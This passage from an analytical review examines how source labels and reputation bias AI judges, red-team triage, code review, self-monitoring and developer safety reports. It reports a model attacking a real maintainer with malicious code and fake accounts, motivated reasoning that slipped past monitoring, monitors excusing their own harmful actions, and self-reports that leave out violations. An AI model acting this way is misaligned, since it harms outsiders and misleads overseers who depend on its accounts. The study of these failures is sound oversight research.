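| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
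| Mistral 7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

In most of these experiments, one model wrote the summaries as paraphrases of each other, so a tie was usually the right answer. Without labels, judges with locked notes declared a tie in 82% to 94% of such cases, while judges that gave a direct verdict almost never did. Frequent ties probably explain some of the stability, but not all of it. Judges that only considered the criteria also declared a tie in 71% to 84% of cases, yet they changed their verdicts about as often as judges that gave a direct verdict.

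The direct verdicts less clearly followed the labels. They shifted toward the summary the true labels favoured, but hardly at all toward the one the false labels favoured. A judge that simply relied on the labels would have shifted toward both. The researchers count the first summary as the favoured one under true labels and the second under false labels, so a judge that tended to pick the first summary whenever labels appeared could produce the same pattern. They say they randomised the order, which makes that explanation less likely.

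The method also needs testing on stronger judges and on pairs that differ in quality. All five judges were small models, the task was always summarisation, and the paper reports no confidence intervals. A judge that declares more ties may be less swayed by labels but also worse at noticing which summary is better.

A judge can write down evidence and still override it in the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that ruled for one side of a claim when they should have reported mixed evidence. When these judges had to list the evidence for and against first, most of them usually wrote down the evidence they then overrode. Two open models did so less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. These figures cover only cases where the judge was wrong, so they do not show how often listing the evidence fails. They do suggest calculating the verdict from the recorded scores, so that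 the judge cannot override them.

**Mixed panels** help when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right in 89.6% of cases. Under the statistical model in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a correlation of *ρ* = 0.5 between the votes lowers this to 81.6%, barely better than one judge. The model's predictions came within 2 percentage points of the accuracy measured for the paper's juries.

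Those juries asked one model repeatedly, which tends to repeat its mistakes, so they do not show how well a panel of models from several developers would work. Such a panel could cancel some of the effect of brand names, which pushed Popov's three judges in different directions. It would not cancel the preference for work labelled as human-written, which all 13 models in Haverals and Martin's first experiment shared. The panel's agreement could then make the verdict look more trustworthy than it is.

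### What blinding can cost

Hiding a name sometimes hides information that the evaluator needs. If a user asks a chatbot which company made it, a grader must know the source to tell whether the answer is true. Graders also need other context, such as whether an AI agent that deleted a file had permission to do so. That context need not reveal the developer, so evaluators can often remove the name and keep the rest.

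Safety audits need more than that. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines auditing as checking developers' safety and security claims and assessing their systems and practices, with access to non-public information. An auditor cannot check whether a company kept a promise without knowing which company made it. Internal documents would usually identify the company anyway.

The order in which versions of a model were produced can matter too. MINT Research describes a proposal by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to let outsiders examine versions of a model saved during training. In one of Apollo's own tests, an early version sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. Anyone interpreting that increase needs to know which version came first, but the people or models that classify each response do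 not.

Evaluators can therefore grade the individual outputs blind, save the grades, and reveal the sources only to whoever interprets the results. The saved grades have to stay fixed, because letting a judge revise them after it learns the sources could undo the blinding. In Tapwal and colleagues' experiment, the judges that gave direct verdicts changed about four in five of their verdicts after learning the true labels.

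## Effects on sorting red-team findings and code for review

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else exploits them. With an AI model, a finding might be a prompt that draws out dangerous instructions, or a task in which the model deletes files without permission. Automated attackers can produce findings much faster than experts can check them, so the reports go through triage, in which a junior analyst or an AI judge gives each one a quick first score and experts examine those that score highest. A label that shifts a score by half a point can therefore decide whether an expert ever reads the report, whereas on a leaderboard it would make the score wrong by that amount.

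Security teams have the same problem with ordinary software. The software company Elastic estimates that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical security flaw report. It used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, or roughly 300 to 850 hours of work. AI-generated reports rose sharply in the first half of 2026.

A report's labels usually name both the system that has the fault and the person or tool that found it. An evaluator may doubt that the fault is serious because they trust the system, or doubt that it exists because they distrust the reporter.

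No published study appears to have tested how provenance or reputation labels affect AI red-team triage. The closest test is in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked Claude models to score how safely an AI agent had behaved in a set of transcripts, some of which showed the agent misleading a user or giving itself extra permissions. A small Claude model had produced all the transcripts, but the prompt attributed each one to either Claude or another company's model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when the prompt named Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and an early version of Mythos Preview by less than 0.1. The test had no review queue or cutoff score, so it cannot show how many reports such shifts would have kept from experts.

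*ADVERSA* (2026) had three models grade replies to attempts to break their safety rules, including replies they had written themselves. With only 15 conversations, it could not determine whether the models graded their own replies more leniently.

### The merge-or-test experiment

Code review offers better evidence because researchers can plant a bug and know it is there. In the code-review experiment with invented names, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, AI reviewers faced a choice much like a triager's. They could merge a piece of code into the project without checking it, or test it first. Testing took 3 minutes, and merging a bug wasted 2 hours.

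The reviewers were three open models: Qwen3.6-27B from Alibaba, Gemma 4 31B from Google and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 100 pairs of short Python programs, identical within each pair except for one planted bug. The results use the 63 pairs that the experimenter or Claude Fable 5.1 had checked. A line in the prompt named the AI model that had supposedly submitted the code. The experimenter used each reviewer's output probabilities to measure how likely it was to merge the code, and compared this with the probability for the same code when the prompt named no model.

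Naming any source made gpt-oss more cautious. It reacted least to OpenAI's names. Among model families, it reacted most to Gemma's, which changed 34 of 126 decisions from merge to test. The label "an external assistant" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of merging by 0.20, even though it has no reputation.

Qwen reacted differently, and its reaction depended on the language of the instructions. The code and the line with the name stayed the same throughout:

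| Qwen's probability of merging | English | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean code, no name | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Buggy code, no name | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Change with an invented name | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Change with a model name it recognised | +0.10 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Change with "Claude Opus 4.6" | +0.19 | +0.03 | +0.08 |

In English, Claude's name changed Qwen's decision more (0.19) than the presence of a bug did (0.07). Recognised names raised the merge rate by 0.10 on average, but invented names raised it by 0.08, so most of the increase did not come from reputation. In Polish and Chinese, invented names lowered the merge rate instead. A team that measured a label effect in English and applied the same correction in Polish could therefore make the bias worse.

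The reviewers shared no clear ranking of models. In English, the correlations between their reactions to the names were 0.15, −0.25 and −0.14, none distinguishable from zero. Each reviewer's ranking was fairly stable, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.96 between two halves of the data. But two of the three comparisons between reviewers used only seven names, too few to rule out moderate agreement.

The results may not apply to stronger reviewers. All three models were small by the standards of late 2026 and ran with their reasoning turned off, so they may have relied on names because they could not find the bugs. The experimenter personally checked only ten pairs, although every clean program passed its tests and every buggy one failed at least one. None of the reviewers could know models from 2025 or 2026, so Qwen was presumably reacting to the name "Claude" rather than to anything it had learned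 about Opus 4.6.

### When a small change in trust changes the decision

If *p* is the chance that the code has a bug, merging costs 120*p* minutes on average, while testing always costs 3. Merging is therefore cheaper only when

*p* < 3/120 = 2.5%

Suppose a reviewer believes that 20% of a model's programs have bugs, and that reading a program and finding nothing wrong divides the odds of a bug by ten. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.025, which is a 2.4% chance. For a model with bugs in 25% of its programs, the same reading leaves a 3.2% chance. If the reviewer's threshold for testing lies between these two figures, the 5-point difference in reputation leads the reviewer to merge the first model's program and test the second's. If the reading had left a chance of about 30%, the reviewer would have tested both.

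A wrong decision this close to the threshold wastes little time. Merging code with a 3.2% chance of a bug without testing it loses 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 3 minutes for the test. When the mistake is larger, too much trust can waste more time than too little, because an unnecessary test takes only 3 minutes and a missed bug can take 2 hours.

Half of the programs in the experiment had bugs, so merging one at random took an average of 57 minutes more than testing it. If Claude's name raised Qwen's merge rate equally for clean and buggy programs, it added almost 11 minutes per program. gpt-oss merged programs less often whichever name was attached, which would have saved time. In a project where only 1% of changes had bugs, the same shift would waste time, since merging would take an average of 1.2 minutes, less than testing.

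### Code credited to a senior or junior engineer

Labels that describe a person can have larger effects. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether pieces of code had security flaws. The prompt credited the code either to a principal security engineer who had worked on Google's Project Zero, a well-known team of flaw hunters, or to a newly hired junior developer. The test used 435 flawed C and C++ functions and their repaired versions. The table shows how much more often five of the models flagged code under the junior developer's name, in percentage points:

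| Reviewer | Flawed code | Repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | −5.8 |

The two columns are nearly equal, so the label changed how often models flagged code but didn't help them tell flawed code from repaired code. They were poor at this anyway, since only 49% to 55% of the functions they flagged had the flaw, and flagging at random would give 50%. This may explain why they relied so heavily on the author label.

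Most of the gap came from the senior-engineer label. Compared with a prompt that named no author, it lowered detection by 7 to 17 points in four of the open models, and the junior label raised it by at most 7 points.

The labels changed Claude's results in both directions, so the average effect was small. It caught 12 flaws only under the junior label and 15 only under the senior one. GPT-5.2 caught 16 more flaws under the senior engineer label than with no author, so it seems to have examined that code more carefully.

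### Code described as safe before review

A reviewer often receives an opinion along with the code, such as a note that an earlier check found no problems. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 flawed files and 250 repaired ones. One version of the prompt was neutral, and another stated that the file was free of a specific type of flaw. That statement cut GPT-4o-mini's detection of flawed files from 97% to 4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 97% to 76%. Claude Opus 4.5's detection fell the least, from 96% to 89%.

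The high starting figures are misleading, because under the neutral prompt the models flagged nearly everything. Sonnet cleared only 4% of the repaired files under that prompt, compared with 45% when the prompt called the code safe. Its accuracy rose 41 points on repaired files and fell 22 points on flawed ones, so the false assurance made it better at telling the two apart. The change may still be worse for triage, because an expert can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a flaw that the reviewer cleared.

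Assurances seem to receive less scrutiny than warnings. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave AI reviewers notes from a program that analyses code, some of them false. With a false note that a missing safety check was present, DeepSeek's chat model detected 64% of flawed functions, down from 75% with true notes about the same operations. With a false note that an existing check was missing, its accuracy on repaired functions rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check and found it.

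Seven newer models showed the same asymmetry on average, and instructions in the prompt did not reliably fix it. Having the model verify each note in a separate step raised DeepSeek's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on new code, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not significant. Because the notes made claims about the code, these results don't isolate the effect of labels. They still suggest that a triager should check a trusted tool's "no problem here" at least as carefully as its alarms.

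### A queue that hides its own mistakes

Suppose a red team files 100 reports about model A and 100 about model B, and all 200 faults are equally serious. The first scores are imprecise and vary normally around 7 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1. Experts examine every report that scores at least 6. Model B's developer has a reputation for care, which lowers the severity scores of faults in B:

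| Points taken off B's scores | Faults in A missed | Faults in B missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 1 | 16 | 50 |

A label effect of half a point, 5% of the scale, nearly doubles the number of faults missed in B.

If the experts always have time for exactly 168 reports, reports about A take the places that reports about B lose. If B's scores were lowered by one point, the experts would examine 95 reports about A and 73 about B. They would still miss 32 faults in total, but 27 of those would be in B.

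The team would not see this problem in its results, because every report the experts opened would describe a serious fault and the triage would seem to work well. With the fixed cutoff and a one-point deduction, the team would confirm 84 faults in A and 50 in B. B would then look safer, which would strengthen the reputation that caused the misses.

Experts can discover this only by reading some of the reports that scored too low to reach them. Suppose the queue also holds 450 harmless reports about each model, all scoring below 6. Then 50 of the 500 unread reports about B describe serious faults, compared with 16 of the 466 about A. A random sample of 60 from each group would contain about six reports of serious faults for B and two for A. The experts should read the samples without the model's name, or the label could affect them too. Reading all 120 reports at 45 minutes each would take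 90 hours, so a team might spread the work over several months.

### Reporter reputation in bug bounties

Bug-bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and their platforms keep a public score for each reporter. HackerOne's score rises by 7 points when a company fixes a reported flaw and falls by 10 when it closes a report as spam. HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* describes a second score, Signal, which is the reporter's average points per report.

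Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, looked for favouritism in HackerOne's public records. They found 259 pairs of similarly worded reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 155 pairs and the worse outcome in 66. In the other 38 pairs, the reporters had equal reputations. Excluding those ties, the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

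This association is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Reports with similar wording can describe flaws that differ in seriousness. In the paper's example, one company fixed a flaw while another project dismissed the same type of flaw because it put nothing sensitive at risk on its site. The reputation scores, taken from reporters' profiles, also date from after the decisions, so each accepted report had already raised its author's score.

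Zheng and colleagues also trained a model to predict which reports were valid. Among the reports it rejected, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from high-reputation reporters and 31% of those from low-reputation ones. This gap could arise without the leniency toward trusted names that the researchers infer from it, because high-reputation reporters may submit a larger share of valid reports. The paper's figures imply that reviewers accepted about 93% of all reports from high-reputation reporters and 79% from low-reputation ones. If the model wrongly rejected 4.5% of valid reports and correctly rejected 40% of invalid ones in both groups, the gap would be 59% to 30%. To test for leniency, an experiment would have to show reviewers the same report under different names, as Huber and colleagues did with a finance paper.

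The same evidence may count differently depending on who presents it. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (Lee, 2026), six models settled an invented dispute between a student and a professor, one of whom had a medical report. The report tended to protect the student when the student held it, but did not give the professor the same protection. The party with the report also had a different injury, so the report alone may not explain how the models treated either side.

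### AI-written reports and code

The label "AI-written" has become important in sorting reports because AI-written reports have multiplied so fast. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) records that fake reports have overwhelmed some programmes and forced some to suspend. AI judges have not been a dependable filter. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5 recognised only 28% of invalid reports, though newer models may do better. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* describes AI agents that now close clear spam and duplicates. The company introduced them only after they proved more accurate than its existing process.

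No experiment appears to have measured how the label itself affects bounty reviewers, but surveys have asked programmers about AI-written code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers. The respondents did not reject AI-written changes outright, but they wanted a limited scope, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When judging newcomers, they valued visible participation in the review more than the reputation on a profile.

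*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) also surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written code when they remained uncertain about it. Both surveys report what people say they do, not how they actually review.

### When a reporter's record is worth using

A reporter's track record is most useful before anyone has read the report, when there is no other evidence of quality. Suppose 40 reports arrive each day and a team can examine 10. Ten come from reporters whose claims are valid 60% of the time, and 30 come from newcomers whose claims are valid 5% of the time. The team would find about two valid reports a day if it picked at random, and six if it read the proven reporters' submissions first.

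Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, used to sort reports by severity alone, but it now has a faster queue for people with a long and accurate record. The faster queue changes who waits and, if the staff run out of time every day, whose reports they never read.

HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation* acknowledges that many researchers improve with each failed attempt, so their past performance does not determine how well they will do next. Yet the platform's rules can make a bad start hard to overcome. According to HackerOne, a falling score limits how many reports a researcher may submit, which leaves fewer chances to raise it.

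A reporter's track record should count for much less once a report includes proof. GitHub asks reporters for a working demonstration of the flaw, whatever tools they used to find it. If the staff can reproduce the flaw from the demonstration, the reporter's name adds almost no evidence, just as reputation gets no weight in the weighted estimate when the reading is exact.

The team in the example could also reserve two of its ten daily review slots for newcomers chosen at random. It would then find an average of 4.9 valid reports a day instead of 6, but newcomers could build a record, and the team would learn whether newcomers' reports were still valid 5% of the time.

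## Self-reports from trusted systems in oversight

People who oversee AI systems rely heavily on self-reports, in which a system or its developer describes its own conduct, reasons or safety. Nobody can check every statement, so a reader may use the source's name to decide how much to check, as someone triaging red-team findings might. But the source of a self-report is describing itself, and might look bad as a result.

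| Self-report | Usual readers | What a trusted name could add | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge's explanation of its verdict | The people running the evaluation | Evidence that its earlier explanations named what really moved its verdicts | Changing one factor, such as a label, and judging again |
| A model's account of its own conduct | Users, the developer's safety staff, AI monitors | Evidence that its earlier accounts matched the logs | Logs, changed files, repeated runs |
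| A developer's report on its models | Regulators, customers, the public | Evidence that outsiders confirmed its earlier claims | Outside experts with access to the models and internal data |

A good record on one kind of statement does not transfer to another. A judge may deserve its reputation for accurate verdicts and still fail to report what influenced them. In the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, the judges almost never mentioned the source labels that shifted their choices.

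### How models weigh a peer's answer against their own

In a multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and then keep or revise their own. The majority answer becomes the final answer. An AI supervisor faces a similar choice when another agent's report contradicts its own check, because it must decide whether to keep its conclusion or revise it.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, ran debates among five copies of the same model. Each copy saw its own previous answer, labelled as its own, and another answer labelled as a peer's. When the two answers differed, the researchers recorded how often the copy switched to the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy).

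Their formal model gives each possible answer an amount of support, and the chance that a copy gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. Suppose a copy's own answer starts with support *a*₁ and its peer's with *a*₂. Reading the two answers adds *w*₁ to the first and *w*₂ to the second. If *T* is the total support afterwards, then

conformity = (*a*₂ + *w*₂) / *T*

obstinacy = (*a*₁ + *w*₁) / *T*

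conformity − obstinacy = [(*a*₂ − *a*₁) + (*w*₂ − *w*₁)] / *T*

*a*₂ − *a*₁ reflects the copy's prior support for the two answers, and *w*₂ − *w*₁ reflects whose answers they were. If both answers start with 2 units of support and the copy adds 1 to its own and 3 to its peer's, it switches 5/8 of the time and stays 3/8, a gap of 25 percentage points. Without labels, the copy should add the same amount to each answer, which removes the gap.

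Choi and colleagues tested this by removing the labels. The table shows conformity minus obstinacy, in percentage points, on medical questions:

| Model | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | +60.8 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +43.5 | +2.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +23.6 | +3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +15.1 | −15.7 |
| Mistral 7B | −8.2 | −6.7 |

Across these five models and four sets of questions, the labels pushed models toward the peer's answer in 18 of 20 cases. Removing the labels cut the average size of the gap from 23 points to 7, but this worked less well than the formal model predicts. Llama went from favouring its peer on medical questions to favouring itself by about as much, perhaps because it recognised its own answer or reacted to the order of the two answers.

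A peer's reputation cannot justify this deference, because the peer was a copy of the same model. Chae and colleagues also found the opposite bias, with judges giving higher scores to work labelled as their own. The tasks may explain the difference. A model that has to revise its answer after seeing a peer disagree may treat the disagreement as a hint that it was wrong, while a model scoring a single piece of work gets no such hint.

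Some deference is useful because a peer may have the right answer. On the medical questions, removing labels made Qwen2.5 32B 64.3% less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 14.9% less likely to abandon a wrong answer for a peer's right one. Among copies of one model, the two situations should be about equally common. If so, removing labels helps overall if the model with labels abandoned right answers at least 23% as often as it corrected wrong ones (0.149/0.643).

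That reasoning fails when the peers differ in ability. If one agent is a reliable specialist, hiding which answer came from it discards good evidence. The models were also fairly small, so stronger ones may defer less.

### Monitors that rate their own actions

Developers sometimes ask a model to check an action it has just taken. *Self-Attribution Bias* compares two ways of telling the model that the action is its own. One is a sentence in the prompt stating who wrote it. The other is the structure of the conversation, placing the action in the model's earlier turn or in the same reply as the rating.

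Naming the code's author in the prompt had little effect. Average ratings of unsafe code typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt credited the code to the monitor, to another model or to no one. The structure of the conversation mattered much more. When GPT-5 rated its own code changes in a new conversation, it ranked a working change above a broken one in about 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when it gave the rating in the turn after writing the code and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same reply as the code, with the ratings of broken code rising most.

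A routine test of the monitor could miss this problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, it ranked about 99% of pairs correctly in every format. A developer who tested a monitor only on another model's work could therefore expect 99% accuracy but get 89% in use.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Judgments reversed toward leniency 5 to 10 times as often as toward severity. In one code-review test, monitors were five times as likely to approve code that implemented malicious instructions hidden in the files if the code appeared as their own work. Letting monitors reason more did not consistently improve their judgments.

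Hiding the author's name would do little to reduce this bias, because the name was not the main cause. Moving the action to a new conversation helps more, but it takes more computation because the monitor must reread everything. The tests used short tasks, so they don't measure the bias after an agent has worked for hours.

A monitor may also be too lenient towards models like itself. Models appear to predict their own behaviour better than other models can, so the monitor that best predicts a system may be a close relative with the same values and blind spots. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) asked models trained to have different characters to score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. This is mildly reassuring about favouritism but less so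 about blind spots, because a monitor that cannot detect a certain fault will miss it in any model's work. How models score stories may also be a poor guide to how they would score misconduct.

OpenAI has tried to improve self-reports by training models to write confessions, which are separate statements about whether an answer broke the rules. *Self-Attribution Bias* lists confessions among the methods that implicitly present the work as the monitor's own, the condition that produced leniency in its experiment. Confession training could overcome that leniency, but the experiment compared conversation formats and did not test such training. To measure how much leniency remains, researchers could take answers with known violations and compare a model's confessions with its ratings of the same answers in a new conversation.

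### When a model's answers and actions disagree

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran cybersecurity tests of AI models with internet access switched on. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

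Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it. They took the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue its task and inserted up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

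Once the researchers had added about four facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 facts, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5's answers were correct, but an overseer could draw the wrong conclusion from them. Someone who heard that an attack would harm a real person might reasonably expect the model not to attack. The questions were about the situation, so the answers do not show how well Mythos 5 would have predicted its own behaviour.

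Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models, all from Anthropic.

The models' written reasoning was also incomplete. Depending on the model, it mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the models often gave reasons that did not support their conclusions. Mythos 5, for example, took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers use such files too.

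Every clearly invalid reason supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as evidence of motivated reasoning. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and reviewers are less likely to judge an argument invalid when its conclusion is true. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability does not explain them.

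Such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic concluded that its monitoring would probably have missed a similar incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's stated reasons made its actions look acceptable.

### An outside review of a developer's claims

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the chance that its models cause a catastrophe through misalignment, by acting on aims their developer did not intend. The company rated this risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report, as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's argument is a chain of claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misalignment.

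METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, which will become less true as models improve. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

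They accepted much less of the argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The doubt about the methods matters most in deciding how far to trust the rating. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the developer would report "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If its methods would also produce "low" 80% of the time when the risk is high, the report reduces the chance of high risk only from 10% to 8.6%. If they would do so just 20% of the time, the chance falls to 2.3%. An honest developer with weak methods would be in the first situation, and its reputation for honesty would not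 make its rating more informative.

For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could compare its claims with its evidence but could not run their own tests. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a veto can still bias the public record if it keeps harsher reviews from appearing.

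METR has previously assessed a conclusion separately from the support given for it. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, METR found that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

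METR had much more internal data for the August review of automated research. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore still have to rely partly on reputation, though relying on METR's is better than relying on Anthropic's because METR has less to gain from a favourable finding.

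Anthropic's corrections show that a sincere report can be incomplete. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff gathering material for METR came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incidents as severe.

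The wider search is stronger evidence than the first, but it relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by Claude models. Having people or another developer's model review a sample would test whether the Claude reviewer had missed anything. The episode also shows that outside scrutiny can help regardless of the outsider's skill, since preparing the files for METR was enough to expose the gap.

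### Changing the author of a report

Zhang and colleagues, Mammen and colleagues, and Huber and colleagues each found that changing a source's reputation while keeping its statement the same could change the verdict.

None of these experiments used a system's or developer's report about its own safety. The experiments on debate and self-monitoring varied whether a statement was the model's own, but did not vary reputation. Anthropic's test with the Mythos Preview transcripts is more relevant because it changed the name of the model whose conduct was being judged, but the transcripts were records of what happened, not the model's own account of it.

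To test the effect directly, researchers could give safety reviewers the same incident report but vary the reputation of the developer named on it. They could measure the reviewers' risk ratings and whether the reviewers ask to see the logs. The second measure might matter more, because most of the harm from a trusted name could come from reviewers ending their inquiry early. Some versions of the report should omit a known fact, to test whether reviewers are less likely to notice the omission when the developer has a good reputation.

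### How far a track record carries

A source whose statements have proved accurate deserves less checking than one whose statements have not. The dispute is about how similar a new case must be to earlier ones for that record to apply.

One of the supports in Anthropic's argument is that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. The measurements by Järviniemi and colleagues suggest caution about this kind of inference. They ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

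| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Someone who judged Mythos 5 by Opus 4.8, or GPT-6 Astra by GPT-5.5, would have expected far too few attempts, and someone who judged Mythos 5.1 by Mythos 5 would have expected far too many. In the weighted estimate, a developer's name has a large *t* for this behaviour, so it should get little weight.

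Even a model's own clean record may be misleading. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasoning usually cited practical obstacles, so it might behave differently if an attack were easier. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, which could explain some or all of their improvement. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results.

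A system's good record on one task also may not predict how it behaves on another. Mythos 5's good answers to questions about harm would have been a poor reason to leave it unsupervised on a long assignment.

A source's incentives can also change with its audience. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a criticism that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the break-ins on a faulty test setup and playing down misaligned goals, then partly retracted this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The company's technical reports on such incidents were more candid, so a track record based on them would have been a weak guide to how candid the letter would be.

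Overseers can also discourage developers from searching for incidents and disclosing them. If overseers lower their trust in a developer each time it discloses an incident, a developer that searches 481 million transcripts will look worse than one that never searches. Giving credit for the quality of the search, separately from what it finds, would reduce this problem.

Finally, a record of a model's self-reports has to measure how often the model admits violations, because its overall accuracy can be high even if it omits most of them. Suppose that two models each break a rule in 10 of 1,000 runs and write a report after every run. The first admits nine of its ten violations, and the second admits two. Their reports are 99.9% and 99.2% accurate, because nearly all of them correctly describe runs with no violation. An auditor who checked 100 random reports from the second model would have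 about a 45% chance of finding no false ones. If the auditor instead checked 50 runs from each model in which the logs already showed a violation, the first model would have admitted about 45 of its violations and the second about 10.
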